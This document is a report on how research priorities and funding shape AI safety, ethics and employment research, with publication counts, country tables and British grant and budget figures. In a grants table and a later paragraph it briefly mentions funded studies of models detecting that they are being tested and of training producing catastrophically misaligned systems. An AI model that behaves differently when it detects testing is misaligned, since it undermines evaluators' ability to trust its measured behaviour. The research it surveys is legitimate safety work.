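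Responsible AI has probably fallen in priority relative to security in Britain, but there is no good evidence that its funding was moved to security. UNESCO faces a more direct threat, because the United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave the organisation at the end of 2026, which would remove about 8 per cent of its budget. The Trump administration objected to UNESCO's social and cultural causes and to its admission of Palestine as a member, rather than to its work on AI.

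The case is even weaker for environmental research, which has grown since 2025. The Paris coalition has roughly doubled its membership, the ITU has its first method for assessing AI systems, and UNEP has its first mandate on the subject. Little of this came with a dedicated budget, but the coalition was designed without one before Britain's institute changed its name, and the Environment Assembly's dispute was about water, energy and who should pay.

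Research on AI's environmental cost may face stronger competition from projects that use AI to help the environment. The coalition's online directory lists 41 initiatives of that kind and 25 on making AI itself greener. UKRI's 2023 package included £13 million for projects to help Britain reach net zero emissions. Companies can sell software that reduces a factory's electricity use, and ministers can publicise it. A study of how much water a data centre uses is harder to sell, and companies and ministers may not welcome its results.

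## Do agendas and money change what is studied?

When papers on a topic multiply after it appears on a list of research priorities, publication counts alone can't show why. The list may have persuaded researchers to take up the topic, or it may have described work already under way. Researchers may also have taken up the topic because funding was available, regardless of the list.

### How to tell the explanations apart

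The simplest check is to compare a topic's growth before and after it joins a priority list. In an invented example, a topic goes from 100 papers a year to 150 in the two years before it is listed, and to 225 in the two years after. It grew by half both times, so the list made no visible difference. If the topic had reached 300 while similar unlisted topics grew by half, the list might account for 75 of those papers. Even then, the list's writers may have chosen a topic they could see was about to grow quickly.

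Researchers also need to allow for the growth of the whole field. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of safety and ethics research at ten major venues, counts 1,898 papers at NeurIPS, the largest conference in its sample, in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025. The number of papers on a topic could therefore nearly triple there without the topic's share of papers increasing.

The best way to isolate the effect of money is to follow teams that only just missed a grant. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so 41 teams wrote a full proposal without getting a grant. The grants changed little if these teams did the same research anyway, but mattered if they went back to other subjects while the winners carried on. The losing teams could also help show whether a list of research problems changes what people study without money, if some of them took up a listed problem they had never worked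 on and stayed with it. With only 41 teams, the answer would be rough, and some teams will have found another funder.

There is some evidence that lists of research questions reflect work already under way. The British institute's list tends to be most detailed in areas where its own staff and collaborators were already working. For example, many of the questions in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* are about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, and debate, in which AI systems argue and a judge decides.

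A country's existing expertise also limits how far a new agenda can change what it studies. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) maps AI topics, placing two topics close together if much the same people write about both. Countries specialise in different parts of the map, and what they have already studied influences what they take up next. A ministry that makes a priority of a topic far from its researchers' experience should therefore probably expect slow results, even if it funds the work well.

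### How much AI research is about safety?

The share is about 2 per cent of all AI research by one count, and about 12 per cent of papers at some leading conferences by another.

The lower figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET at Georgetown University. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes how CSET staff labelled articles by hand to refine and test a definition of AI safety. ETO uses a model to identify articles on a larger scale. The model makes mistakes, so the totals are estimates. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that there were about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. ETO's earlier *The state of global AI safety research* estimated about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022, also 2 per cent of the total.

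The newest data, for 2019 to 2024, imply about 56,000 articles. The three totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate because the periods overlap and, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the latest update improved the data on authors' employers and changed how ETO classifies fields. ETO also defines safety research broadly. The clusters it has highlighted include gender bias and algorithmic fairness, which many people would call responsible AI.

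*Brainrot* (2026) argues that researchers overlook the risks of addiction to AI and of losing skills by relying on it. It looked only at leading conferences on machine learning and language, and found that the number of safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. Their share of all papers grew much less, from about 9 per cent to about 12 per cent.

A count posted on the forum LessWrong shows a much steeper rise. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, safety's share of papers at three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) grew more than 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, though from a tiny starting point. The two counts also differ on the largest subject. In *Brainrot* it is "information hazards", a label that usually covers leaks of private or dangerous information, while in the LessWrong count it is interpretability, the study of how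 models work inside. The counts cover some of the same conferences, so much of the difference probably comes from how the papers were sorted.

The LessWrong count rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024. The first Singapore Consensus appeared in 2025, so it cannot have caused that jump. ChatGPT's success and the Bletchley summit both came early enough to have contributed, but they were too close together for us to separate the effect of better models from that of political attention by timing alone.

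None of these counts measures how much research there is on AI and employment. Economists publish much of it in economics journals and as working papers from bodies such as the ILO, which a count of computer science conference papers misses. Anyone making a fair comparison would have to include those papers and decide whether older studies of robots and automation count as research on AI. Until someone does, the conference figures are not evidence that jobs are studied less than safety.

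### Which countries publish the most?

The United States publishes the most safety research in English, but China is catching up. The table uses 2019 to 2024 figures from ETO's *AI safety* page. The last column shows the share of each country's articles that are highly cited.

| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 14% |
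| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 10% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 19% |

China has quickly narrowed the gap with the United States, which the six-year totals don't show. Assuming output in each country rose by a constant number of articles per year, China published about a quarter as many as the United States in 2019 and about three quarters as many in 2024. India's output grew fastest, but from a very small base, and its articles average 13 citations, compared with 32 to 51 for the other countries in the table.

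ETO probably understates China's share because it leaves out articles published only in Chinese. This may partly explain why China trails in safety. China leads the world in AI publications overall, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Many articles also lack information about where their authors work, so most countries' true shares are likely somewhat higher.

The definition of AI safety affects the counts even more than language does. ETO's total for China averages about 94 articles a month, whereas Concordia AI's 2024 count was nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety. The periods differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Concordia counted only work on the risks of the most advanced models.

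Britain influences other countries' agendas much more than its 4 per cent share of articles would suggest. It started the summits, helps run the International AI Safety Report and coordinates the Network. If publication volume alone determined agendas, China would have a bigger role than Britain in all three.

National agendas also differ more than the research itself. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) compared the ten most common topics in American, Chinese and British papers on large language models. Researchers in all three countries paid a lot of attention to reasoning, adapting models efficiently and preventing hallucinations. Chinese and British researchers work with similar models and run into the same faults, whatever their governments prioritize. But the comparison covers language models in general, and national differences could be larger in a politically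 sensitive field such as safety.

### Did British grants match the Singapore priorities?

The Alignment Project's first grants fit two of the Singapore Consensus's four areas well, judging by six of the 60 projects. The AI Security Institute describes three of the six, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two, and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, describes one. The table matches each project to its nearest area.

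| Project | What it studies | Nearest area |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | A system that checks its own hypotheses and tracks how trustworthy its web sources are | Development |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | Development and control |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | How to make the results of training more predictable | Development |
| Duchi, Johari and Van Roy | What data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Development |
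| Van Roy | How training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk | Risk assessment |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | How models detect that someone is testing them | Risk assessment |

The six projects cover development well, but only one is about control and none is about societal resilience. They are a tenth of the winners and not a random sample, so control may be more common among the other 54. Counting the topics in the institute's full list of awardees would show whether it is.

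The gap in resilience is easier to explain, because the fund's two opening questions are both about how AI systems behave. Someone who wanted to study how to repair vulnerable software faster had little reason to apply. The British government pays for that kind of work from other budgets. The National Cyber Shield, announced in October 2026, includes a £25 million challenge fund for British companies working on AI and cybersecurity, according to HM Treasury. Resilience is therefore not short of British money, though much of it will go to defences rather than research.

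Even a perfect match would not show that the Consensus had guided the grants. Its first edition came out two months before the fund opened, but it drew on an earlier list from the British institute, so the institute could have influenced the Consensus instead. When the second edition singled out models' ability to detect tests as a problem that had become more pressing, five months after the institute announced the winners, Britain was already paying the ELLIS researchers to study it.

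### Five to one for security?

In October 2026 the British government promised an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, about five times the £23 million it promised for the AI Economics Institute.

The economics institute will get £7.7 million a year for three years. The £120 million has no stated period. If it is also spread over three years, the annual funding ratio will stay at five to one. Over two years, it would be nearly eight to one.

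The gap is wider once existing budgets are counted. An extra £40 million a year would raise the AI Security Institute's planned annual budget to £100 million, ten times the £10 million a year the Treasury cites for research on jobs and industry.

Yet the economics institute may be growing faster. If the £10 million includes the new £7.7 million, as seems likely, its annual budget has more than quadrupled from about £2.3 million. The security institute's budget would rise by two thirds. A minister could therefore use the same Budget to argue that the government had put security first or that it had given more priority to jobs.

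The same £1 million buys different amounts of research in each institute. Testing the most advanced models takes a lot of computing power, as well as engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. Economists mostly need good data, and the government already holds much of it, but linking those records to company data could take years of expensive legal and technical work.

Neither sum is only for the subject its institute is known for. The £120 million will also pay for technical standards, and the economics institute studies growth and productivity as well as jobs. Universities and other government departments also research both subjects. The comparison is therefore some evidence of ministers' priorities in one Budget, but a poor measure of how much Britain spends on studying AI safety and employment.

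### Do companies change the research they pay for?

Papers that thank a company for money differ slightly in subject from other papers, but this does not prove that the money changed their subjects. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, concentrating on 2018 to 2022. They searched the acknowledgements for funders and separated companies from public bodies and charities. Companies funded about 10 per cent of the papers, public or non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent, and the rest named no funder. The companies' share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

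The study compared subjects by the fields each group of papers cited. In company-funded papers, 77 per cent of citations went to ten fields, compared with 75 per cent in papers with public or charitable funding and 72 per cent in unfunded papers. Company-funded papers drew more on linguistics, while papers with public or charitable funding drew more on theory. Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, on average about three months newer than the work cited by unfunded papers.

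These differences are small. Gnewuch and colleagues also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, because it cites other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average. But the other two groups cite papers from their own group at rates even further above average, so the pattern is not unique to company-funded research.

The gap in attention is much larger. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for those without funding. If researchers choose their next project partly from what they read, companies could influence many researchers they don't fund. But well-funded teams may also be cited more because they are better known or publish software that others need to cite, such as PyTorch, a widely used programming tool from Meta.

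Two of the study's other figures exaggerate the effect. The study reports that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4 per cent of those with public or charitable money. But the threshold for high impact was 570 citations for the first group and 893 for the second, because the measure sets a higher threshold for a larger group. The study also finds a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, and concludes that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation. The correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent.

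The main objection to reading any of this as influence is that companies may pick researchers who already share their interests. A firm that sells translation software will probably fund people who already study language, and their papers would have cited linguists even without the grant. A better study would follow researchers before and after they first took a company's money, and compare them with colleagues who had similar interests but never took any.

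A company that funds only researchers who already agree with it can still affect what is studied, even if it changes no one's mind. Its money lets them hire students and buy computing power. After a few years they may have trained much of the next generation of researchers, while a rival with an equally good idea but no grant has moved on to something else.

The case that money influences researchers' conclusions is even weaker. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. This is a good reason to require authors to disclose such ties, but it does not show that authors with ties judged the companies more favourably than authors without them. Testing that would mean comparing what the two groups concluded about the same product.

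The same question applies to foundations in AI safety, where a few specialised funders and organisations once accounted for much of the work. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, they were behind five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of 954 in 2026. They therefore account directly for about 15 per cent of the increase. Their indirect effect could be larger, because researchers rarely acknowledge in their papers the fellowship that brought them into the field years earlier.
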